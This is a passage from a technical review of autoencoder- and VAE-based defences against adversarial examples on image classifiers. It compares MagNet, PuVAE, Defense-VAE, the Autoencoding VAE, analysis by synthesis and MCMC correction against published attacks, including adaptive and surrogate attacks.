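Six of the ten attacks are weak tests of MagNet, because the unprotected classifier still labelled between 72% and 97% of the attacked images correctly. They include the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues at sizes of only 0.005 and 0.01. The other four are better tests. DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest point where its label changes, reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 19.1%, and MagNet restored it to 99.4%. Three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small perturbation that still changes the label, reduced accuracy to 0%. MagNet raised it to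 99.5% against the L2 version, 99.8% against the L-infinity version, and 92.0% against the L0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible.

These scores reflect detection as well as reconstruction, because Meng counts an attacked image as handled correctly if a detector rejects it. On CIFAR-10, for example, MagNet scored 100% against a one-step attack of size 0.05 but only 86.8% on clean images. Reconstruction can hardly make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones, so the detectors must have contributed.

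Meng also varied the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. Higher confidence requires a larger perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the reformer corrected most images at low confidence and became less effective as confidence rose, while the detectors improved. Their combined score dipped at intermediate confidence but stayed above 80%. So even in Meng's own tests, reconstruction alone worked mainly against small perturbations.

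Meng's pictures of digits suggest that the reformer removed most of the perturbation when it was small. The perturbations had no obvious pattern, but the differences between the reformed and clean digits were shaped like the digits, as one would expect if what remained was mainly the autoencoder's own reconstruction error.

Meng did not expect MagNet to withstand an attacker who knows its parameters, because a reformer followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, and any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples. To test this, Meng attacked the reformer and the CIFAR-10 classifier as one network, which reduced accuracy to 0%. The test left out the detectors because the Carlini–Wagner attack can handle only one network.

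Meng's answer was to keep the attacker from knowing which autoencoder was in use. The idea comes from cryptography, where an attacker may know the whole method except the key. Meng trained $n$ autoencoders $r_1, \dots, r_n$ together, with the loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, r_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{MSE}\Big(r_i(x),\, \tfrac1n \sum_{j=1}^n r_j(x)\Big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum rewards good reconstruction, and the second rewards each autoencoder for differing from the group's average.

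When an attacker computed a perturbation on one of MagNet's eight autoencoders and MagNet used a different one, accuracy stayed above 90%. When MagNet picked an autoencoder at random, accuracy was about 81%. This is roughly the expected result, because the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight and $\frac78 \times 92.5\% \approx 81\%$. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations computed on a single autoencoder transfer badly to the others. It doesn't show whether an attacker could fool all eight at once, which Meng assumed would become harder as the collection grew. Carlini and Wagner soon got past MagNet with a surrogate attack.

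### PuVAE and its separate class manifolds

*PuVAE* (Purifying Variational Autoencoder; Hwang et al., 2019) applied the idea to an actual VAE. The model receives a class label along with the image and learns a separate manifold for each class, so the decoder doesn't have to connect different classes on one manifold.

Nobody knows the correct label of an incoming image, so PuVAE tries them all. It reconstructs the input $x'$ once under each label $c$, giving $r_c(x')$, and passes on the reconstruction nearest to the input, the one with label

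$$c^* = \arg\min_c \|x' - r_c(x')\|.$$

PuVAE's training loss combines the usual reconstruction and KL terms with a classifier's loss on the reconstruction, which penalises reconstructions that the classifier mislabels. It therefore needs labelled training images but no adversarial ones. Hwang and colleagues measured PuVAE at about 130 times the speed of Defense-GAN.

The choice of the nearest reconstruction is itself a classification. If the reconstruction under the label 7 always looks like a 7, the protected classifier only has to read off a decision that PuVAE has already made. In an ideal case that decision even comes with a guarantee. Suppose each $r_c$ returned the nearest point on the manifold of class $c$, and let the clean image lie at distance $e$ from its own class's manifold and $m$ from the nearest other one. A perturbation $\delta$ can change either distance by at most $\|\delta\|$.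 The correct class therefore wins whenever $e + \|\delta\| < m - \|\delta\|$, which means

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m-e}{2}.$$

This would hold whatever the attacker knew. But training doesn't guarantee that a VAE's encoder finds the nearest point, and the bound is too small to cover large perturbations. A one-step perturbation of size 0.3 on MNIST can have an L2 length of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, so $m - e$ would have to exceed 16.8. Two digits are rarely that far apart, because most pixels are black in both. If PuVAE does well at this size, it is because the perturbation doesn't happen to point towards another class.

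Hwang and colleagues report that PuVAE was competitive with the best defences of the time against various attacks. The supplement to *PuVAE* shows digits before and after purification from a one-step attack of size 0.3. A purified 1 keeps the slant of the original, so at least some of the individual digit survives. A class-conditional VAE could in principle do well without preserving such detail, by drawing a standard 7 for every 7.

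### Why MagNet did badly in a later test

MagNet did much worse when Samangouei and colleagues tested their own version of it on MNIST. Meng had reported 100% accuracy against one-step attacks, but their version scored between 46% and 76% against one-step attacks of size 0.3 that they computed on a substitute network. In one of the eight pairings of classifier and substitute, it reduced accuracy from 80.5% to 67.6%. Against one-step attacks that they label white-box, it scored between 8% and 19%.

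One obvious difference is the size of the perturbation. A perturbation of 0.3 is thirty times as large as Meng's largest one-step attack on MNIST, which was 0.01. Meng had already found that the reformer weakens as perturbations grow.

Meng designed MagNet's detectors to catch large perturbations, so size alone does not convincingly explain the low scores. But Samangouei and colleagues may have left the detectors out. They describe MagNet as a reformer and specify only an encoder for their version, with a 128-number code and a different design from Meng's. If they did omit the detectors, the low scores are for the reformer alone. The most likely explanation is therefore the combination of large perturbations and missing detectors.

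The comparison is still useful to someone who needs a label for every image, since a detector that rejects an image doesn't provide one, and Defense-GAN scored at least 88% against the same substitute attacks without rejecting any images. But the result is weak evidence against MagNet as Meng designed it.

### Patches and JPEG compression

JPEG compression, like a VAE, discards detail from an image. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block coarsely, or not at all. Because it involves no training, it is a useful baseline. If a VAE removes adversarial perturbations no better than JPEG does, its learned manifold of natural images may be contributing little.

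Luo and Pfister (2018) made this comparison in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*. They trained VAEs only to reconstruct clean images, whereas *Defense-VAE* (2018) trains on pairs of attacked and clean images. Their attacker knows the classifier's parameters but nothing about the VAE, although they call the attacks white-box. They measured a perturbation by its L2 norm relative to the image's.

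On digits, the VAE was clearly better than JPEG compression. A one-step attack with a relative size of 0.257 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 40.8%. JPEG at a quality setting of 23 raised it to 50.5%, and the VAE raised it to 84.5%. On CIFAR-10, the VAE was only slightly better. At a relative size of 0.197, accuracy was 9.4% without a defence, 20.1% with JPEG and 23.3% with the VAE.

For larger images they used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition, each 299 pixels square. Training a VAE on whole photographs would have taken too long, so they trained it on square patches. To purify a photograph, they cut it into patches, reconstructed each one, averaged any overlaps and smoothed the result to hide the seams. They also gave the KL term less weight than usual, to get sharper reconstructions with less randomness, which brings the VAE closer to a plain autoencoder. Without a defence or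 an attack, the classifier got 94.5% of the photographs right. Under a one-step attack its accuracy was:

| Relative size of perturbation | No defence | JPEG, quality 23 | JPEG, quality 10 | VAE, 16-pixel patches | VAE, 64-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 35.0% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| 0.066 | 21.5% | 59.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| 0.167 | 25.3% | 40.1% | 54.8% | 47.0% | 56.3% |

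Methods that discard less of the image do better against small perturbations and worse against large ones. JPEG at quality 23 keeps more detail than at quality 10. The VAE for 16-pixel patches reduces 768 colour values to 512 numbers in the encoder's last layer, while the one for 64-pixel patches reduces 12,288 to 1,024. Luo and Pfister noticed the same trade-off when they increased the overlap between patches, which gave better pictures but preserved more of the perturbation.

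On photographs, a VAE did about as well as JPEG at a suitable setting, even though Luo and Pfister took the training patches from the same 1,000 photographs they used for testing, which should have favoured the VAE. The smoothing filter also helped, raising accuracy by roughly 10% on both clean and attacked images. A VAE trained on patches learns only what small pieces of a photograph look like, so this result only partly tests the manifold argument. But it shows that a defence can recover many labels without modelling the manifold of whole images.

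Luo and Pfister also chose a VAE because they hoped its random codes would make it harder to attack. They saw attack and defence as a game in which a player with a fixed strategy is easy to exploit. But their attacks didn't account for the VAE, so the experiments couldn't test whether the randomness helped.

### Perturbations not designed to survive

Li, Wu and Yan (2025) make a recent version of this claim in *Def-VAE*. They train a VAE on clean images and use its codes to recognise adversarial inputs and identify their original classes. They say their method doesn't depend on the model or the attack, and report high success rates on various datasets. In the abstract, they don't state what the attackers knew, so the success rates are hard to compare with MagNet's.

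MagNet and the VAE by Luo and Pfister scored best against perturbations that nobody had designed to survive reconstruction. On images of digits, there is good evidence that an autoencoder trained without adversarial examples often removes enough of such perturbations for the classifier to recover the correct label. The evidence on photographs is weaker. Meng acknowledged that MagNet's results might have been so good only because the attacks available in 2017 were too weak.

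That caution was justified. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, got past MagNet with an attack that took no account of it. They used a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises

$$c\, h(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta\|\delta\|_1,$$

where $h$ is lowest when the classifier firmly prefers a wrong label, and $c$ and $\beta$ are weights. The L1 term favours perturbations that change a few important pixels. At each step, the attack restores any pixel that has changed by no more than $\beta$ and reduces the other changes by $\beta$.

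About 90% of the resulting images got past MagNet on MNIST and about 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. Meng's earlier results contained a hint of this weakness, since MagNet's lowest score on MNIST was against the attack that changes as few pixels as possible.

Lu and colleagues may have attacked a weaker version of MagNet, because they trained their own copy and couldn't reproduce Meng's published results. Their successful perturbations on MNIST were also longer, with an average L2 length of about 2.8 compared with 1.5 for the ordinary attack. But length alone doesn't explain the difference. They raised the ordinary attack's confidence from 0 to 40, which makes its perturbations larger, and MagNet still handled about 90% or more of the images at every setting.

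Lu and colleagues then tried to repair MagNet. On MNIST, adding two detectors that compare class probabilities reduced the attack's best success rate from about 90% to 56%. Widening the autoencoder's layers from 3 filters to 256 improved MagNet against the ordinary attack, but the L1 attack still succeeded up to 94% of the time. Training the autoencoders on absolute instead of squared error didn't stop the attack either.

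## The case that the autoencoder must be trained or run as a denoiser

Training an autoencoder on clean images rewards it for reproducing its input. It never has to turn a perturbed image into a clean one, so training doesn't penalise it for copying the perturbation. Li and Ji, who developed Defense-VAE, object to plain reconstruction for this reason.

Researchers who share this concern still use VAEs, but they train or run them as denoisers. Some train the encoder to ignore perturbations. Others keep an ordinary VAE and replace the quick pass through the encoder with a slower search for a better image or code.

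### Training on attacked and clean pairs

*Defense-VAE* makes one change to the VAE objective. The encoder receives the attacked image $x+\delta$, but the reconstruction term compares the output with the clean image $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x+\delta)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Li and Ji used denoising training with adversarial perturbations in place of random noise. They made twelve attacked versions of every training image, using three attacks at four settings each. The attacks were Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, a variant that begins with a random step, and the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

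On MNIST, accuracy averaged over the three attacks and four classifiers was 7.56% without a defence and 94.90% with the VAE, compared with 98.05% on clean digits. Retraining the classifiers on the VAE's outputs raised the average to 96.13%, and training the VAE and classifier together raised it to 97.61%, so that last figure is partly due to changes in the classifier. Results were weaker on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the VAE raised accuracy from 10.3% to 79.2%, not far below the 84.1% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 5.4% to 44.3%, compared with 78.6% on clean images.

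Li and Ji describe some of these attacks as white-box, but every attack they describe targets the classifier alone. Even in their black-box tests, the attacker's substitute network imitates the bare classifier, not the classifier with the VAE in front. The 94.90% result is therefore for attacks that don't take the defence into account. An adaptive attack would have been easy to compute, since Defense-VAE is a single pass through two ordinary networks. Gu and Rigazio had already shown in 2014 how badly a plain autoencoder trained on such pairs could do against an adaptive attack.

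Training on pairs also requires the defender to guess which attacks to include, which plain reconstruction does not. Li and Ji tested how much this choice matters on Fashion-MNIST by leaving one attack at a time out of the training set. Leaving out either one-step attack made little difference, presumably because the two are similar. Leaving out the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced average accuracy against it from 84% to 38%. Accuracy recovered to 82% when they added DeepFool, which produces similar perturbations, to the training set.

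Extending the two-pixel example suggests why. If each image has a second off-manifold pixel, the encoder computes $x + a_1y_1 + a_2y_2$. Training on attacks that change only $y_1$ drives $a_1$ to 0 but leaves $a_2$ unchanged. Random noise in every pixel would drive both to 0, though more weakly along any one direction than an attack concentrated on that direction.

In one of the black-box tests, a classifier got 73.7% of the purified images right but only 71.6% of the original clean ones. Perhaps the VAE's outputs are more typical of their class and so easier to recognise. Another possible explanation is that the perturbations contain information about the correct label, which the one-step attack normally uses to compute them. A VAE trained on many thousands of such perturbations could learn to exploit this information, but it would lose the benefit as soon as the attacker changed method.

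It's unclear how much of the gain comes from using a VAE, because Li and Ji didn't train a plain autoencoder on the same pairs for comparison. Gu and Rigazio's plain autoencoder had already brought one network's error under attacks that ignored the defence nearly down to its error on clean inputs. The training pairs probably account for most of the improvement, and these experiments provide no evidence that the KL term or the random codes add to it.

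### Making the encoder agree with the decoder

Cemgil and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoder. They reason that if the decoder models natural images well, codes from the true posterior should already barely change under small perturbations. The linear VAE's encoder is this posterior, but a deep VAE's encoder is trained to match it only at the training images.

They illustrated this with a toy VAE in which images and codes could take only a limited number of values, so simple tables could replace the neural networks. After training, the encoder and decoder matched closely on the training images. But the encoder assigned quite different codes to neighbouring images outside the training set, including images that the decoder produced with high probability. The coloured digit that drifts under repeated encoding and decoding shows the same fault in a real network.

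*Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves a self-consistency result for VAEs whose decoders add almost no noise. This and the previous result can both be true, because the proof concerns the best possible encoder output for each image, given a fixed decoder, and training on a limited set of images doesn't optimise the encoder for the images in between.

The remedy proposed by Cemgil and colleagues, the Autoencoding VAE, adds a second round of encoding to each training step:

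1. Encode a training image $x$ and draw a code $z$ from the resulting cloud.
2. Decode $z$ into a new image $\tilde{x} = g(z)$.
3. Encode $\tilde{x}$ and draw a code $z'$.
4. Penalise the encoder if $z'$ is far from $z$.

The full objective is the usual evidence lower bound plus

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\rho(z'|z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\phi(z'|\tilde{x})\big],$$

where $p_\rho(z'|z)$ is a Gaussian with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$ in each coordinate. Up to a constant, the first term equals $-\|z'-\rho z\|^2/(2(1-\rho^2))$. With $\rho = 0.975$, the setting in their main experiment, this is about $-10\,\|z'-\rho z\|^2$, so even modest disagreements are expensive. The second term rewards a wide cloud around the new code, which stops the encoder from reducing it to a point. The training procedure treats $\tilde{x}$ as a fixed image, so the decoder can't reduce the penalty by changing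 its output.

To test the codes, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its mean codes. They then ran an adaptive attack on the encoder and classifier together, using projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size. Because the classifier takes the code as input, not a reconstruction, the results show how well the encoder resists perturbations but not whether the reconstructed image is clean.

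The first test set was ColorMNIST, which consists of MNIST digits in seven colours. The table shows digit classification accuracy under L-infinity attacks and training time relative to an ordinary VAE.

| Training | No attack | Size 0.1 | Size 0.2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 |
| Ordinary VAE, then further training on its own outputs | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 |
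| Smooth Encoder, trained on attacks up to size 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 |

The version with further training is the best evidence that agreement between encoder and decoder matters. It started from a finished VAE, kept the decoder fixed and used neither training images nor attacks, yet accuracy against attacks of size 0.1 rose from 5.8% to 72.8%. Training on attacks worked better when the attacks were large enough. But when Cemgil and colleagues trained the Smooth Encoder only on attacks up to size 0.1, its accuracy fell to 1.8% at size 0.2, compared with 54.8% for the Autoencoding VAE, which was trained without attacks.

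The second test used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, with perturbations of size 0.1. An ordinary VAE's robust accuracy was close to zero on every task. The Autoencoding VAE scored 91.5% for detecting a moustache, 85.2% for baldness and 68.9% for glasses, but only 7.3% for lipstick and 3.6% for smiling.

The Autoencoding VAE probably resisted attack on baldness and moustaches because both are rare in CelebA. About 2% of the faces are bald and 4% have a moustache, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 98% and 96% of the time, almost exactly what the Autoencoding VAE scored without an attack. A classifier that leans so heavily towards one answer is hard to push to the other. The method gave hardly any protection on smiling and lipstick, which divide the faces almost evenly. The ordinary VAE failed even on the rare attributes, so the consistency term did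 help, but the CelebA results are much weaker than the highest figures suggest.

The two-pixel example also raises a doubt about why the method works. That autoencoder is already consistent for every value of $a$, so the penalty wouldn't rule out an encoder that multiplies off-manifold perturbations by five. Adding pixel noise to $\tilde{x}$ before re-encoding it would penalise a large $a$, but the published algorithm encodes the decoder's output without noise. Cemgil and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of robustness. The ColorMNIST results are good evidence that consistency training can help a deep encoder, but consistency alone doesn't explain them.

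### Raising the likelihood bound of an image

A defender can also correct incoming images without changing the training. Yang and colleagues' method uses the VAE's evidence lower bound as a measure of how natural an image is. It changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the bound.

This can repair a fault that a single round trip would leave in place. In the two-pixel example, the image $(x,y)$ has the reconstruction $(x+ay, 0)$, so its squared reconstruction error is

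$$(ay)^2 + y^2 = (1+a^2)\,y^2.$$

The reconstruction error depends only on $y$, so gradient descent on it moves the image straight down to $(x, 0)$, the nearest natural image, whatever the value of $a$. For any linear autoencoder that projects images onto a subspace, gradient descent on the reconstruction error likewise leads to the nearest point of the subspace, even if the projection is oblique. With a deep network, the search can stop too early because some unnatural images also have low reconstruction error.

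The KL part of the bound pulls codes towards more typical ones. *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) stresses that natural images are spread unevenly over the manifold, so some points on it are much more probable than others. Raising the bound could therefore counter some on-manifold perturbations, by moving a face that an attack has pushed into a rare region of the manifold back towards a common one. But the KL part also pulls clean images, including unusual but genuine faces, towards typical images, and the original may not be among them.

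Tu and colleagues used this kind of purification against patch attacks, which heavily alter one region of an image, and report significantly better classification on CelebA and Fashion-MNIST. Yang and colleagues report that their version provides some robustness even when the attacker knows about the defense.

### Analysis by synthesis

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection to purification, that the classifier remains as fragile as before even if a generative model first projects every image onto the manifold. Natural images vary so much that an attacker can usually find an input whose projection still fools the classifier. The paper's method, analysis by synthesis, therefore has no separate classifier.

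They trained one VAE for each digit. To classify an image $x$, they search each class's VAE for the code that explains the image best. For class $c$, with decoder $g_c$, the score is

$$\ell_c^*(x) = \max_z \Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - g_c(z)\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2\Big]$$

plus a constant, and the class with the highest score wins. The encoders have no role once training is over, because an attacker can fool an encoder like any other network. Instead the search tries 8,000 random codes in each VAE and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. *PuVAE* also compares reconstructions under every class, but it relies on its encoder to find them.

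Dropping the encoder makes a guarantee possible. Let $e$ be the distance from the clean image to its best reconstruction under the correct class, with code $z^*$, and let $d$ be the distance to the nearest image that another class's decoder can produce. Applying the argument for an ideal PuVAE to these scores shows that the correct class still wins against a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ if

$$\epsilon < \frac{d-e}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2\|z^*\|^2}{2(d+e)}.$$

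The first part is the PuVAE bound, and the second subtracts an amount for the prior, which may favour the wrong class's code. The bound holds against any attacker, as long as the search finds the best code. On MNIST, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed L2 length of 0.69.

To see how much larger a perturbation the method could withstand in practice, they ran many attacks and counted an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded. The search makes exact gradients unavailable, so they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the predicted label, and transferred perturbations from other networks. They also designed an attack for their own method, which repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards its reconstruction under the most likely wrong class. Accuracy under the combined attacks was:

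| Model | No attack | L2 length 1.5 | L-infinity size 0.3 | 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, black-and-white input | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, black-and-white input | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

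The comparison models help separate the VAEs' contribution from other factors. Against L-infinity attacks, most of the protection came from rounding every pixel to black or white. An ordinary network with rounding scored 64%, while the VAEs without rounding scored only 8%. The VAEs clearly helped for the other two norms. Against perturbations with an L2 length of 1.5, they scored 80%, compared with 53% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Successful attacks on the VAEs also tended to produce digits that a person might find ambiguous, as one would expect if the model had learned what each digit looks like.

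These are among the best results for any VAE-based defence against attacks that take the defence into account, though Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the missing gradients may have given their method an unfair advantage. The method also hasn't scaled, classifying only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary experiment.

### Correcting the code by sampling

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, kept the encoder but treated its output as a first guess. They assumed that an attack moves the code to a region that is improbable under the decoder, given the image. The defender can then move the code back by sampling from the true posterior, which requires only the decoder and the prior because it is proportional to $p_\theta(x'|z)\,p(z)$ for an incoming image $x'$.

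They sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws from a distribution by taking many small random steps. The method treats the code as a ball on a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, tracks it for a few steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the positions match the posterior distribution in the long run. In the two-pixel example, with a nearly noiseless decoder, the code would settle close to $x$ whatever the value of $a$, because the posterior doesn't involve the encoder.

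Kuzina and colleagues bound how far the corrected codes for $x+\delta$ can be from the encoder's codes for the clean image $x$. The bound has one term for stopping the sampling early, one for the encoder's error on the clean image, and one for the perturbation. The perturbation term shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\|\delta\|}$ as $\delta$ approaches zero.

The last part sounds reassuring, but it describes only the limit of very small perturbations. In a linear VAE, a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ along a singular direction of strength $s$ separates the two posteriors by a KL divergence of

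$$\frac{s^2\,\|\delta\|^2}{2v(s^2+v)}.$$

With $s^2 = 9$, $v = 0.01$ and a length of 1, this is about 50. The corresponding part of their bound, the square root of half the divergence, is 5. The distance it limits cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information here. It becomes useful only for perturbations that are small compared with the decoder's noise.

In the main experiments, the attacker knew the encoder and, where there was one, the classifier reading its codes, but ignored the correction. Sampling made the reconstructions much more stable. On ColorMNIST, under attacks of size 0.2, the similarity between the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images rose from 0.19 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 means identical. Classification improved less:

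| Task | No attack | Size 0.1 | Size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% | 5% → 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% | 1% → 13% |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% | 2% → 11% |
| ColorMNIST, colour | 100% → 100% | 6% → 68% | 6% → 62% |

Each entry gives the accuracy before and after adding the correction. Accuracy on clean images fell in three of the four tasks, although the abstract states that performance on them doesn't fall. That claim does hold for reconstruction error, which improved. A likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that the linear classifiers were trained on the encoder's codes, and sampling replaces these with codes from a somewhat different distribution. Retraining the classifiers on sampled codes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

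Cemgil and colleagues reported 88% accuracy on ColorMNIST digits at size 0.1, compared with 16% for sampling, though the two sets of experiments may differ in their details. Kuzina and colleagues also found that their ordinary VAE had a much lower mean squared error on ColorMNIST than Cemgil and colleagues had reported for theirs (261 versus about 1,369), so they suspected a mistake in the earlier work and contacted its authors. This difference in image quality doesn't directly concern robustness, and the two ordinary VAEs were about equally fragile, with accuracies of 4% and 5.8% at size 0.1.

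Kuzina and colleagues also tried an attack that takes the sampling into account and found it much harder to construct. In this test they measured how similar the reconstructions were, not classification accuracy, and they used only projected gradient descent. They left stronger adaptive attacks to future work. When an attack has to go through a long random search, its failure is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker's gradient may have been poor.

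### How test-time defences fare when attackers adapt

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine published defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. They tested most of them on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported. Four made an already robust classifier worse, and running time rose by a factor of 2 to 518. Two of the paper's authors, Gowal and Cemgil, had also worked on the Autoencoding VAE.

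The original tests often relied on perturbations computed for the bare classifier, or on gradients that the defence made useless. To get round the second problem, Croce and colleagues approximated the gradient. They ran the defence normally to obtain its output, but computed the gradient as if the defence returned its input unchanged, or used gradients from its intermediate steps. For defences with random steps, they averaged the gradient over many runs. The approximate gradient only has to be accurate enough to find a perturbation that works.

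None of the nine defences is a VAE that reconstructs images. The closest, by Chen and colleagues (2021), adjusts the activations inside a classifier so that PCA or a shallow autoencoder can reconstruct them well. Croce and colleagues built a PCA version and tested it at the smaller perturbation size of 2/255. Its accuracy was 34.5% against an attack on the bare classifier, which scored 0%. When they attacked the defence directly, accuracy fell to 9.5%, and to 5.6% with a stronger version of the attack. Projecting onto a learned subspace thus removed many perturbations, but few of those designed to survive it.

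A defence built on explicit denoising was more robust. Yoon and colleagues trained an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to natural images, to remove Gaussian noise. Their defence adds noise to the input, denoises it in a few steps and averages the classifier's outputs over ten repetitions. They reported an accuracy of 69.7%, which Croce and colleagues reduced to 33.7%, still well above the undefended classifier's 0%. This gives some support to the view that a purifier should learn to denoise, but the randomness may also have contributed, and a stronger attack might lower the accuracy further.

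The warning applies most directly to the VAE methods that search or sample, since an attacker has trouble computing gradients through them. Schott and colleagues anticipated much of it by using attacks that don't need gradients, while Kuzina and colleagues anticipated only part of it. The warning about iterative procedures doesn't apply to Defense-VAE or the Autoencoding VAE, because an attacker can compute exact gradients through both. Cemgil and colleagues tested the Autoencoding VAE this way, using gradients through the encoder and classifier, but Li and Ji describe no such test of Defense-VAE.

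Some later work still treats the difficulty of computing gradients as protection. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) replaces the VAE with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models, and searches for a code whose image matches the input. It argues that gradient-based attacks have difficulty because the perturbation cannot directly influence the search. But the search compares each candidate with the perturbed image, so the perturbation affects the result, and an attacker can try to exploit this with approximate gradients or without gradients.

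A defence's robust accuracy also depends on the classifier behind the purifier. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023), which purifies images step by step with a VAE trained on clean data, notes that many purification methods perform poorly unless the classifier has had adversarial training. In such cases, the robust accuracy of the whole system is little evidence of how well the purifier works. AID-purifier, one of the defences that Croce and colleagues tested, scored 43.8% on CIFAR-10 under a direct attack, while its adversarially trained classifier scored 49.3% without the purifier. The 43.8% would be a good result for a purifier used with an ordinary classifier.

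## The case that the autoencoder is one more network to attack

An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a deeper classifier. An attacker who has both networks can compute the gradient of the combination almost as easily as that of the classifier alone. Sceptics see no reason why the deeper network should be harder to fool.

For small perturbations there is a simple condition for when it is. Let $w$ be the gradient of the classifier's score and $J$ the Jacobian of the round trip through the autoencoder. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the score by about $w^\top J\delta$. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the most damaging one points along $J^\top w$ and changes the score by

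$$\epsilon\,\|J^\top w\|.$$

Without the autoencoder, the most damaging perturbation changes the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$, so the autoencoder helps against an informed attacker only if $J^\top w$ is shorter than $w$. If $J$ is an orthogonal projection, $J^\top w$ is never longer than $w$, but with other autoencoders it can be. For the oblique two-pixel autoencoder with $a=5$ and a classifier whose score depends only on the first pixel, $w = (1, 0)$ and $J^\top w = (1, 5)$, so the attacker needs a perturbation only about a fifth as long as it would without the autoencoder.

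Training on clean images does little to rule out such a $J$, because it hardly constrains $J$ along directions that lead off the manifold, and these are most of the directions an attacker can use.

### The surrogate attack on MagNet

Meng had already reduced a MagNet reformer and its classifier to 0% accuracy by attacking them as one network, and so relied on keeping the autoencoder's parameters secret. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got past MagNet without those parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own to the published design and searched for one perturbed image $x'$ that would fool all the copies at once. The search minimises

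$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\,0\big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second, $R_j$ is a copied reformer, and $\ell$ reaches its lowest value once the classifier scores the attacker's chosen label above every other label by a set margin. In the third, $D_j$ is the score of a copied detector, which rejects the image if the score exceeds $\tau_j$. The weights $c$ and $d$ balance the three terms. Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that $x'$ would pass the real ones with some margin. They then tested $x'$ on a MagNet built from 16 other autoencoders.

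For each of 1,000 test images they picked a wrong label at random, and the attack had to produce exactly that label. They tested two other defences as well, this time with full knowledge of the defence. One was APE-GAN, a purifier related to MagNet. The other left the images alone and trained the classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations:

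| Defence | Dataset | Attack success | Length without defence | Length with defence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Noise in training | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.66 | 30% |
| Noise in training | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 18% |

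The MagNet figures probably make the defence look stronger than it is. A perturbation has to be somewhat larger to transfer to unseen autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner also didn't tune the attack's settings, though they expected tuning to make the perturbations smaller.

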